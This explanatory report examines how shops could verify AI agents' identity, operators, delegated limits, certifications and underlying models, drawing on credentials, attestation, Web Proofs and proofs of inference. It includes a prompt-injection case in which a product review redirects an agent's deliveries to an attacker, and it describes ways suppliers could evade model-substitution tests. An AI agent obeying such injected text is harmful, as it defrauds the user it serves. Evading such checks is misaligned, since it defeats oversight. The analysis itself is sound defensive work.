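| Subject | Entry in the sample card | What a site can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of collecting data | "search" | Almost nothing, because the operator uses the data elsewhere |
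| Trigger | "fetcher", meaning that a user started the request | Very little |
| Compliance with robots.txt | false | Whether the agent requests pages that the file closes to it |
| Expected traffic | 10 requests a second on average, 100 at most | The rate at this site |
| Contact | A support address | Whether anyone answers |

In May 2026, the draft listed all these entries side by side. In June, Guerreiro and colleagues moved those about the bot's behaviour into a separate part of the card. The rest now follows the format OAuth uses to describe software. In the newest version, dated 27 October, operators answer true or false in the robots.txt entry instead of listing the instructions their agent follows.

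A site fetches the card over HTTPS from an address that also serves as the agent's identifier. The site must refuse redirects and confirm that the card contains that exact address. Nobody on the network can then change "search" to something else. The card doesn't need its own signature, but the draft recommends one if the card contains the operator's public keys instead of a link to them.

Suppose Larkfield ran a crawler, published a card with the purpose "search" and sold the collected pages as training data. The card would reach every site unaltered and Larkfield's keys would match, but the purpose would be false. The October version, unlike the June version, warns that sites "MUST NOT treat these values as verified behavior".

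A false entry can still have consequences for the operator. If Larkfield promises in its card to obey robots.txt and a site's log contains 300 signed requests for pages that the file disallows, the site can show that Larkfield broke a public promise. A log with no such requests is weaker evidence that Larkfield keeps its promise, since the crawler may behave differently at other sites or next week.

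Sites can't yet rely on finding the card through a signed request. Guerreiro and colleagues want the Signature-Agent header to point to it, but under the main Web Bot Auth draft, sites are supposed to ignore a header entry in that form. A site can get the card from the operator or a registry instead. Registries make forgery possible again, because a malicious person might register someone else's details.

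### Why the web standard leaves out intent and reputation

The IETF group developing Web Bot Auth is not chartered to define what "search" means in such a card or to record which operators tell the truth. Its charter puts "defining a vocabulary for the intents of bots" out of scope, along with tracking or assigning reputation. The group does plan to standardize a way for bots to convey more information about themselves, with a target date of April 2026. The Signature Agent Card could fill that role, but in October it was still an individual proposal.

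The charter gives no reasons for the two exclusions. The original proposal for the group gives only the general reason that the organisers wanted a manageable task that would meet the most urgent needs. After a first meeting in Madrid, participants were concerned about the scope and whether the work was achievable, according to IETF's *Web Bot Authentication*. In April 2026, Nottingham still reported disagreement about the scope and questions about the plan to convey additional information.

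The minutes of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF* in Madrid record one speaker's view that knowing a bot's intent could enable different licensing terms. Casey Gowrie of Vercel also mentioned building a reputation for bots. The minutes of a later IETF meeting show that Martin Thomson described the whole problem as one of reputation, while Eric Rescorla worried that a solution might end anonymous browsing.

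A vocabulary would have had limited value anyway, because it would define "search" but wouldn't stop an operator from lying about it. Shared reputation would be even harder, because someone would have to collect complaints from many sites and discard the false ones.

Instead, the protocol lets each site keep its own records, so a site can recognise an operator it has dealt with before. But Meunier and Major define no way for a site to share its opinion of an operator with other sites. A shop that Pantry is visiting for the first time therefore learns nothing about Larkfield's good conduct elsewhere.

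### How a verifiable credential works

An agent can carry an outside party's opinion to the shop. W3C defined a standard format for this, called a verifiable credential. The issuer signs the credential, the holder keeps and presents it, and the verifier checks it. The subject is whoever or whatever the claims describe, and it need not be the holder.

Northgate tests Pantry as a product and never sees most of the 10,000 copies. Its credential could reach Till as follows.

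1. Northgate writes down the result, the date of the test, an expiry date and the public key that Larkfield uses for Pantry. It signs all of this and sends the credential to Larkfield.
2. Larkfield gives a copy to every instance, alongside the credential that links each instance's own key to its number.
3. Instance 4471 presents both credentials to Till.
4. Till confirms that Northgate is on its list of trusted auditors and verifies Northgate's signature.
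5. Till sends a nonce, and 4471 signs it. Till checks the answer against the key in 4471's credential, then checks Larkfield's signature on that credential against the key that Northgate named.
6. Till checks that neither credential has expired and that their issuers haven't revoked them.

The fifth step shows that Larkfield presents the sender as an instance of Pantry. But Till relies on Larkfield to give Pantry's credentials only to copies of the agent that Northgate tested.

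To revoke credentials, Northgate can publish a signed status list, which is a long row of zeros and ones with one position for each credential. Pantry's credential includes its position in the list, say 5,120. Till downloads the list and rejects the credential if there is a one at that position. Because the list covers many credentials, Northgate doesn't learn which one Till is checking. Like a stored key directory, an old copy of the list can miss recent changes.

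*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) compares credentials with ordinary login systems. A verifier can check a credential without asking a central provider each time, and the agent can choose to reveal only the claims a transaction requires. Login systems have better-tested tools for renewing and revoking access. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by putting a credential inside a login token.

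### AgentFacts

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) applies verifiable credentials to agents. It proposes the NANDA index, a directory that holds at most 120 bytes about each agent. Each entry links to a longer file called AgentFacts, which gives the agent's current addresses, skills, test results and certifications. Issuers sign these claims, and operators can update the file without changing the index.

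Issuers could be companies, industry groups or certification authorities. Each would work within a "trust zone", such as a region or an industry, with its own rules for granting and revoking credentials. Zones could accept one another's credentials by cross-signing. Till would still choose which issuers to trust.

The design is meant to allow credentials to be revoked in less than a second, partly by using credentials that last under five minutes. Short lifetimes alone can't achieve this. If Northgate revoked a four-minute credential right after issuing it, Till could still accept it for almost four minutes unless Till also checked a revocation list.

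AgentFacts is a proposal. Raskar and colleagues mention a prototype of the component that directs traffic to agents, but they report no test results. They leave formal rules for revocation and disputes to future work.

Their sample file shows how easily an operator's own claim can look like an independent one. It describes a Salesforce translation agent with a certification level of "verified", and the issuer is Salesforce itself. The design allows operators to certify themselves, so a verifier that checks only for a valid signature and the word "verified" could mistake this for an outside check. The sample also includes a performance score of 4.8 and lists the auditor as "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", which doesn't identify an organisation that could answer for the score.

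### Who answers for the agent

A claim is worth more if the person relying on it can hold someone responsible when it turns out to be false. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, describes identity binding, which means authenticating a legally recognised person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to the way licence plates and registries connect cars to drivers.

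Till doesn't have to learn Ines's name and might learn only that a real person is responsible for the order. A trusted intermediary could hold her name and release it only if, say, a court asked.

Existing systems can vouch for identity in some cases. Banks must check who their customers are, but many online accounts are tied only to a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system.

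An agent may also need to be linked to several parties. When an employee uses an agent at work, responsibility might lie partly with the employee, a manager who reviews the agent's actions, or the company. An investigator can use identity binding to find out whom to approach, but not to determine who is to blame.

Chan and colleagues use the term certification for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent's properties or behaviour. A certificate might cover the tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has, or whether it deletes sensitive information after a task. The certificate should contain only what someone can feasibly know. Northgate could report that Pantry resisted 95 of 100 attempts at prompt injection in March, but it couldn't know that Pantry will never leak an address.

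Sometimes a verifier can check an agent's work and ignore claims about the agent. If an agent sells software, the buyer can test the code. Till can wait for Pantry's payment to clear before shipping the saucepans, whatever Pantry's certificates contain.

### What the user authorised

Neither Larkfield nor Northgate can vouch for what Ines wants. South and colleagues propose a delegation token that she signs herself. It is based on the systems that let people use an account from one service to log in to another.

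1. Ines logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about her.
2. She registers Pantry with the provider. A second token describes the agent.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes. It lists what Pantry may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. Pantry presents the tokens to Till, which verifies the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together and compares the order with the limits.

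If the limit is $200 per order, Till can accept an order for $150 and reject one for $250, whatever Larkfield says Pantry is allowed to do. The token can't show that Ines wanted these particular saucepans. An attacker who hijacked Pantry could still place orders, but only within her limits.

The difficult part is writing limits that a computer can enforce. Ines might tell Pantry to buy "the usual things, nothing extravagant", and two shops could reasonably disagree about what that covers. South and colleagues consider such instructions too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. They suggest that a language model turn the instructions into precise rules for Ines to review and approve. The rules might let Pantry spend up to $200 per order on household goods delivered to her home.

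A rule can easily restrict which accounts, files or websites an agent may use, because someone can list them, but open-ended tasks are harder to define. Pantry could ask Ines about every unclear case, but people who receive too many such requests tend to approve them without reading. The framework is a proposal, and the paper leaves the question of how reliably language models can write the rules to later research.

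### Pantry's claims one by one

Chan and colleagues leave open who should make each claim about an agent and how others could verify it. The answers for Pantry's ID could be as follows.

| Claim | Who can know | How Till can check | When it goes stale | What Till may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier: pantry:4471 | Larkfield, which assigned it | A nonce and Larkfield's credential for the instance | When Larkfield retires the instance or someone steals its key | The sender can use 4471's key |
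| Name: Pantry | Larkfield, which chose it | Larkfield's signature | Rarely | Larkfield calls this agent Pantry |
| Operator: Larkfield | Larkfield, and anyone who has checked its company records | Larkfield's signature, plus evidence that the company owns the domain | When Larkfield sells the product or the domain | Larkfield has put its name to this agent |
| Model: Tern 2 | Larkfield, and the model's developer if it runs the model | Mostly by trusting Larkfield | At the next update | Larkfield says that it uses Tern 2 |
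| Purpose: buying household goods for one customer | Larkfield knows the design, and Ines knows her request | By comparing Pantry's actions with the claim | Within seconds, if someone hijacks Pantry | Larkfield intends Pantry for this use |
| Spending limit: $200 per order | Ines | Her delegation token | When she changes her mind or the token expires | Ines allowed orders up to this amount |
| Safety certificate: passed Northgate's test | Northgate | Northgate's credential and status list | When Larkfield changes the model, instructions or tools | Northgate says that the version it tested passed on that date |

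The purpose is the weakest of these as a prediction, because nobody can know what Pantry will do next. It is more useful to Till as a limit. If Pantry claims to buy household goods, Till can refuse to sell it gift cards. An attacker who copies the purpose can then buy only household goods, which are less useful to a thief.

The spending limit is easy for Till to enforce because it applies to each order separately. But it would allow ten orders of $199 at ten different shops. A limit of $500 a month would cap total spending, but no single shop could enforce it, since each sees only its own sales. A company that sees every payment, such as Ines's bank, would have to track the total.

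The safety certificate can go out of date and still pass every check. Suppose Northgate tests Pantry in March and signs a certificate for one year. In April, Larkfield gives Pantry a tool for reading customers' email, which exposes it to new prompt injections. The certificate will remain valid until the following March unless Northgate learns about the change and revokes it. Larkfield is best placed to report the change but has a commercial reason not to. Northgate could require Larkfield to report such changes, or issue certificates for shorter periods and test more often.

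Till doesn't need every claim for every transaction. If it is selling a saucepan for cash paid in advance, which model Pantry uses hardly matters. But a recent security test becomes relevant before Till shows Ines's past orders to Pantry.

### When issuers compete on leniency

Northgate's certificate is useful to Till only if Northgate tests carefully, but Till doesn't see the tests. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices. The company claimed to verify privacy policies but often didn't. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. This is an example of adverse selection, in which a certificate attracts the applicants who least deserve it.

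Competition between issuers could have the same effect. Suppose half of 1,000 shopping agents are careful with customers' data. Northgate passes 90% of the careful agents and 10% of the careless ones, so it certifies 500 agents, of which 450 are careful.

A rival auditor then opens and passes every applicant. The 500 agents that failed Northgate's test get certified there, and 450 of them are careless. A shop that knows how the two auditors differ should treat the rival's certificate as a warning. If a shop accepts either certificate, it admits all 1,000 agents, just as it would with no requirement.

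The rival can stay in business as long as enough shops fail to distinguish it from Northgate. Operators choose and pay the auditor, while shops and their customers suffer when a certificate is wrong. If the rival takes Northgate's customers, Northgate will be under pressure to make its test easier. The TRUSTe case is a documented example of a lax issuer, but it doesn't establish that competition made the issuer lax.

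Raskar and colleagues mention the option of requiring certificates from two auditors, which would partly solve the problem. If each auditor passes 10% of careless agents and their mistakes are independent, a careless agent has a 1% chance of passing both tests. But an operator might apply to ten auditors and show Till only the certificates it obtained. A careless agent has about a 26% chance of passing at least two of ten such tests. Auditors could keep operators from hiding failed tests by publishing failures as well as passes.

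Cross-signing can also weaken the requirement. If Northgate cross-signs an auditor in another region, Till may accept certificates from that auditor without ever having assessed it. Till can prevent this by keeping its own list of accepted auditors and ignoring cross-signatures, but it will then turn away some agents with good certificates from auditors it doesn't know.

Chan and colleagues suggest that someone oversee the certifiers and require them to disclose how they work. Till can also check Northgate's certificate against Till's own records. If agents with the certificate cause as many fraudulent orders as similar agents without it, Till has no reason to treat them better. Shops have a reason to trust an auditor's signature if the agents it certifies cause fewer problems than similar uncertified agents at many shops over several years.

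## Can anyone prove which model and software an agent is running?

Northgate's certificate covers Pantry only while Larkfield runs the version the auditor tested. The signatures in Pantry's ID don't show whether Larkfield has since replaced the model, Tern 2, with a cheaper one.

Till can't look inside Larkfield's machines. It receives only text, and many models could have written the same order for a saucepan. Asking Pantry doesn't help, because Larkfield controls the computer that generates the answer. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, a developer's description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that a company is running that model.

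Larkfield may not know the answer either. Many operators rent a model from a supplier through an API, which lets software send prompts and receive responses. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that a routing service may secretly substitute another model to save money, or that an attacker may tamper with the text in transit.

Some resellers appear to substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 models from three popular services by sending crafted prompts and comparing the replies with those of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through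 the shadow services.

An unstable service can give worse answers without changing the model, so Zhang and colleagues count a result as evidence of substitution only if the replies match those of another specific model. The failure rate they report covers three unofficial resellers and is weak evidence about official suppliers.

### Testing the answers

An auditor can compare a service's answers with those of the claimed model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of doing this and shows how a dishonest supplier could defeat each.

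The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it what it is. Models usually gave their family name, but they correctly stated details such as their size less than 5% of the time. They also usually claimed another identity when a hidden instruction told them to. Another method is to train a classifier to recognise each model's style. In earlier research, such classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when the classifiers had to distinguish a model from a quantized copy, which stores its numbers less precisely and costs less to run.

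A third method, model equality testing, collects many answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. It detected the substitution for some large models when the supplier replaced every answer. When the supplier replaced only 20% with answers from a quantized copy, the test flagged the supplier about as often as it would flag an honest one. Benchmark scores are also unreliable, because a supplier can recognise well-known test questions, send those to the real model and send all other questions to a cheaper one.

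Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed *API-TAIL* to catch partial substitution. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer. For the word or word fragment (token) at position *t*, the surprise *s*ₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. The model's probabilities also determine the expected surprise *H*ₜ and its variance *σ*ₜ². The score of a whole answer is

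*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Most answers from the claimed model should score near zero. But honest suppliers use different settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how varied the answers are. These settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one set-up, more than 7 such answers out of 200 raised an alarm. If a supplier substituted 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 would not come from the claimed model, and the test would detect the substitution if enough of them scored above 3.

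In trials on 26 services that appeared honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Mei and colleagues simulated cheating by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers from the claimed one. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Model equality testing, adapted to the same conditions, detected no substitution in the set-ups where they tried it. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

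The test has trouble detecting substitutes that are closely related to the claimed model. It caught one substitute, the previous release of the same model served by the model's own developer, at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so outsiders can't use the test on closed models.

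Agents can also complicate the test by adding instructions to each prompt. One service in the trials did this, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Pantry always adds Larkfield's instructions, so an auditor who tested Tern 2 through Pantry could mistake the effect of those instructions for a different model.

*AgentProv* (2026) checks an agent's model by its actions instead of its prose. It puts the model in prepared situations, records which tools it calls, and compares those choices with a trusted copy's. It told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested. Like benchmark questions, the prepared situations would lose their value if a supplier learned to recognise them.

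### Remote attestation step by step

If the supplier cooperates, the verifier can get evidence from the machine itself. In remote attestation, a chip signs a report about the software it is running. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing the program inside. Nvidia has built such protection into its recent AI GPUs.

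Suppose Larkfield runs both Pantry and Tern 2 in a protected environment on one machine. Till could check them as follows.

1. The hardware hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The software creates a key pair. The private key never leaves the protected environment.
3. Till sends a nonce.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and the new public key with a secret key of its own.
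5. Till verifies the signature and the chip maker's certificate for the chip's key, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. Till compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved software.
7. Till uses the new public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

Without the nonce, Larkfield could save Monday's report, install different software on Tuesday and keep presenting the saved report. Without the last step, it could pass Till's questions to a machine with the approved software while doing business with Till from a different machine.

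The comparison in step 6 works only if Till knows which software the expected value belongs to. Cai and colleagues say this requires open-source components and some way to distribute or verify the hashes of models. Northgate could help by including in its certificate the measurement of the version it tested. If Larkfield then gave Pantry a new tool, the measurement would change and Till would see that the certificate no longer applied. But a harmless security fix would also change the measurement, so Northgate would have to approve each update before Till accepted it.

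The measurement in step 1 covers what the hardware loaded at the start, but much of what determines an agent's behaviour arrives later or runs elsewhere.

| Part of the agent | Why the first measurement can miss it | How Larkfield could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The software may load them later, as data | Have the measured software hash the weights and add the hash to the report |
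| Instructions | Larkfield can change them without changing the program | Hash them as well, and publish the approved text or its hash |
| Memory | It changes with every conversation | Sign a record of each change, since no expected value exists |
| Remote tools and models | They run on other companies' machines | Get separate evidence from each company |

An accurate report can still mislead if it leaves out these parts. For example, if Larkfield's protected program forwards every prompt to a supplier's API, the report proves which program forwards them but provides no evidence about the model that answers.

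The hardware slows a model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) on one Nvidia GPU, with and without protection. Protection reduced tokens per second by about 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 requests at once, which is closer to how commercial services work. The obstacle is that suppliers have to install suitable machines and offer the reports. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the method ties a supplier to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, those companies' own AI chips.

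### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation also requires Till to believe that nobody can extract the secret key from the chip. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that weakened this assumption for Intel and AMD processors. They attached inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the data passing through. Some of the attacks recovered attestation keys. With such a key, an operator could run any model and sign a report identifying it as Tern 2.

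Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these protections to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. That limit may be acceptable to a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and worries about hackers. It is a serious problem for Till, because Larkfield, the party Till wants to check, may own the machine. The weakness lies partly in how the hardware encrypts memory, so a software update can't easily remove it. In December 2025, *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues) still listed key extraction among the weaknesses of trusted hardware.

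Till could reduce the risk by accepting reports only from machines in a cloud company's data centre, if that company has no stake in whether Larkfield is honest. Till would then be trusting the cloud company's staff as well as the chip's maker.

### An ID made from the agent's parts

Since an agent may combine its operator's code with a remote model and several remote tools, one attestation report rarely covers all of it. Grigor and colleagues propose an Agent Identity Document (AID), which lists each part of an agent and how to verify what that part does. The agent's identifier is a hash of the document:

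ID = H(AID)

In Pantry's AID, the model's entry might list its name, Tern 2, and its supplier's web address. It would also contain hashes of the rules for building requests and reading answers, and the public key needed to check proofs about the model. A price-search tool would have its own entry, perhaps with a different type of proof.

This identifier is stricter than a name Larkfield chooses. If Larkfield replaced Tern 2 with Tern 3 in the document, the hash would change and Pantry would have a new identifier. Shops that trusted the old identifier would have no record of the new one, so Larkfield would need a signed link between the two to keep Pantry's reputation through an ordinary update.

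Suppose Pantry is buying a saucepan. Tern 2 requests a price search, the tool returns a price of $150, and Tern 2 writes the order. Larkfield collects a proof for each of the three steps and sends them to Till with the order. Till verifies each proof and checks that the steps fit together. For example, the $150 the tool returned must also appear in the next request to Tern 2. Without this second check, Larkfield could combine genuine proofs from different conversations into a false history. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is secure only against attackers that every component proof can withstand, so one weak proof can make the whole combination insecure.

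They mainly use Web Proofs for models and tools that an agent reaches through an API. A record of an ordinary encrypted connection wouldn't convince Till, because Larkfield has the session keys and could invent the supplier's answer afterwards. In a Web Proof, an outside party called a notary helps set up the encryption, so Larkfield can't complete the connection alone. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without being able to read it. Larkfield can then show Till the relevant passages while keeping its API password hidden.

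The method is practical because the supplier doesn't have to change anything. But the proof shows only that the supplier's server gave a particular answer to a particular request. The framework assumes that the supplier runs the model it advertises, so Till can detect Larkfield replacing Tern 2's answers, but not the supplier running a different model in place of Tern 2. The notary could also help Larkfield forge a conversation.

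Grigor and colleagues measured the delay a Web Proof adds for five models from several companies. A short request to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds directly and 2.46 seconds with a Web Proof. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a request with a Web Proof took 6.61 seconds, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. Across the five models, the first message took roughly 15 to 80% longer with a Web Proof than without one, and the 32nd took two to eight times as long. Summarising older messages would limit the growth in delay.

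The request can also go through a protected environment that attests to what passed through it. This added at most about 20% overhead, but the environment has to handle the conversation in readable form. For a demonstration agent that trades cryptocurrency, the researchers used this method for public market data and Web Proofs for the model. Each trading decision took 5.8 seconds, which hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

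The proofs don't stop Larkfield from choosing among genuine results. It could run Pantry ten times, receive ten different orders and send Till the one it prefers. It could also reuse an old proof, since the scheme doesn't yet guarantee that a proof is recent.

### Proving the computation itself

Cryptographic proofs can verify inference (the process in which a model computes an answer), which Web Proofs leave unverified. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to a specific set of model weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. The verifier needs neither the weights nor trusted hardware to check the proof. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier also learns nothing about the weights except that they produced the answer from that prompt.

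A simple check of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, illustrates how someone can verify a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a supplier states that *AB* = *C* for three large matrices. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and checks whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

The check needs only three matrix-vector multiplications, which is far less work than computing *AB*. If the calculation uses whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, a random *r* hides an error in *C* with probability at most 1/*p*. With a prime of about two billion, the check would miss fewer than one error in a billion. Proofs of inference apply more elaborate random checks to every operation in the model, without giving the verifier the matrices.

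These systems can now handle large models. In 2024, zkLLM could prove answers from models with up to 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve for a model with about 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system for models with about 32 billion. The figures for zkLLM's proof size come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the rest come from Solberg's comparison.

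| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | About 32 billion | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Proving time | Under 15 minutes per answer | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches of 24 |
| Size of a proof | 183 kB for a 7-billion-parameter model | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB |
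| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The systems differ in how much they prove. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, while a FlashProve proof by default covers one token and shows that it was the model's top choice after the preceding text. The supplier could have produced that preceding text in some other way. FlashProve also has an optional setting that covers every token but applies a looser test.

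Proving an answer takes much longer than computing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as it takes to compute it, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is small next to a $150 order, but Pantry might call its model 20 times while shopping. If each call were that long, the proofs would cost $1.28 and keep one GPU busy for half an hour. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal service takes to read the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range.

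Sable's proofs also leak information about the model's weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely, so the system suits open models, whose weights are already public.

A less obvious difficulty is that these systems prove the computation of a modified model. Commercial services calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the service groups its requests. The proofs require exact whole numbers, so the designers convert the model first. Sable's version of one model agrees with the original on the most likely token in only 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The proof applies to what customers used only if the supplier serves them the converted model.

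Song's design tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen pieces of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. If a fraction *σ* of the pieces is bad, *k* random samples catch at least one bad piece with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*. The supplier can discard an unlucky sample and try again, so *k* must be large enough that cheating is unlikely to succeed even after an enormous number of attempts. If half the pieces are bad, 105 samples all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a supplier who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds with probability of about 2⁻⁴¹.

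At the design's default setting, a supplier can skip just under half of the work or substitute just under half of the tokens and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as many samples and almost proportionally more computation. In the main measurement so far, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds under a weaker security setting. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run.

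A verifier that has the weights can avoid most of this expense. With *TOPLOC*, the supplier records a compressed fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier repeats the calculations on the finished text, which is faster than generating it, and compares the results with the fingerprint. *TOPLOC* reports tests in which the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. The verifier also needs the full prompt, which in Pantry's case might include Ines's private messages.

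Even a perfect proof identifies the model by a commitment, not by the name "Tern 2". Anyone can compute the commitment for an open model from its published weights. If the model is closed, Till has to trust the developer's claim that the commitment belongs to Tern 2, although Till can still tell whether the weights have changed since Northgate's test.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it establishes | Whom Till must trust | Cost | Readiness |
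|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing answers | A batch of answers probably did or didn't come from the claimed model | The auditor, and the supplier's conduct between audits | Under $0.16 and a few GPU minutes | Usable now for open models |
| Recomputing with TOPLOC | An answer fits a certain model, prompt and precision | Nobody else, if Till has the weights and the prompt | A partial repeat of the calculation | Usable for open models if the supplier cooperates |
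| Remote attestation | Certain software started on a protected machine | The chip's maker, whoever has physical access, and whoever published the expected value | 3 to 16% in one test | Hardware on sale, but suppliers must offer reports |
| Web Proofs | A certain server gave a certain answer | The notary and the model's supplier | 15 to 80% more time at first, and up to eight times as long later | Working prototype |
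| Full proofs of inference | Committed weights produced the tokens that the proof covers | Whoever links the commitment to a model's name | Roughly 40 to 95 times the normal computing time | Open-source prototypes |
| Sampled proofs | Most of the calculation was correct | The same party as for full proofs | Depends on how much cheating the verifier tolerates | Early prototypes |

If Tern 2 is an open model and Larkfield runs it on rented machines, attestation is the most practical choice for routine orders. Larkfield could add full proofs for the few decisions that justify the wait. If Tern 2 is a closed model behind a supplier's API, Larkfield can offer Web Proofs today, but Till must still trust the supplier's claim about which model answered.

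Till may not need to know which model Pantry is running. Pantry's ID included the model's name so that a shop could take extra care with models that have known weaknesses. Taking that care with every agent might be easier for the shop than checking which model each one runs.

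## What can still mislead a defender when every signature is valid?

An order for saucepans can still be fraudulent even if Till has run every check described so far and found that Larkfield's key is the right one, the sender has answered Till's nonce, and Northgate's certificate hasn't expired.

### Five bad orders with good signatures

A thief might break into Larkfield's server, copy instance 4471's private key and order saucepans for delivery to a rented garage. Till can't detect this from the signature, because the key works the same way for anyone who holds it. Larkfield could detect it if Till regularly sent it a list of orders signed in Pantry's name, since the thief's order wouldn't be in Larkfield's own records. A chip that never releases the key would prevent the copying, but a thief who controlled the server could still have the chip sign orders.

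The key holder may be lying. For example, a company called Brightbasket could sign every request correctly and say its agent buys household goods, when the agent is testing stolen card numbers. Checking the ID wouldn't expose the lie, but a run of declined cards would.

An issuer may be careless or corrupt. Northgate might certify Brightbasket's agent without testing it, or a registry might give an impostor a credential that names Larkfield as the operator. Either way, Till sees a valid signature from an issuer on its list. Larkfield could find the false credential if the registry published every credential it issued. Till could discover Northgate's carelessness only from its own fraud records.

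Hostile text may have steered a genuine agent. While comparing prices, Pantry reads a product review that contains an instruction to send all orders to a new address. It buys the saucepans Ines wanted and has them delivered to the attacker. Larkfield is honest, its keys are safe, and remote attestation would still show the approved software, because the software hasn't changed. If Ines's delegation token allows deliveries only to her home, Till can reject the order. Otherwise Till would have to ask her about the new address.

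The operator may have abandoned an identity with a bad record. Till blocks Brightbasket's domain on Monday, and on Tuesday the owner returns with a new domain, a new key and a new company name. Till sees a newcomer with no history. Only evidence from outside the ID, such as a shared bank account, could connect the two identities.

Phone companies, software makers and email providers have used authentication against impostors for years, so their records give some idea of how common these problems could become.

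### Caller ID and its three grades

Caller ID numbers used to be as easy to forge as a user-agent string. Now, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the US phone company that puts a call onto the internet-based phone network signs the caller's number and adds a grade, called an attestation, for how much it knows about the caller. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, describes the three attestation levels.

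The table adds robocall rates from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls to hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software. The last column is an estimate that combines those rates with the share of calls at each level.

| Level | What the signing company states | Robocalls among calls at this level | Share of all signed robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
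| A (full) | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% | About 39% |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the link to the number | 3.8% | About 16% |
| C (gateway) | It doesn't know who made the call, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | 7.8% | About 45% |

An A-level attestation is weak evidence that a signed call isn't a robocall. About 72% of signed calls that weren't robocalls had one, compared with 39% of signed robocalls, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.8.

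Some robocalls are legal, so these figures don't measure crime directly. The FCC cites a finding by Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, that 48% of illegal calls had an A. The FCC gives no matching figures for B and C. Phone companies trace suspected illegal calls back through the network. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the company where the call began had signed it in 65% of that year's traces.

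Some of those signatures were probably accurate. An A means that the caller may use the number, so a fraudster calling from their own number can properly receive one. Others were wrong. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that had forged numbers and played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. It had relied on its customer's own statement about the right to use the numbers. The FCC also cites data from the first half of 2025 in which carriers outside the top tier gave an A to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with about 8% for certain top-tier carriers.

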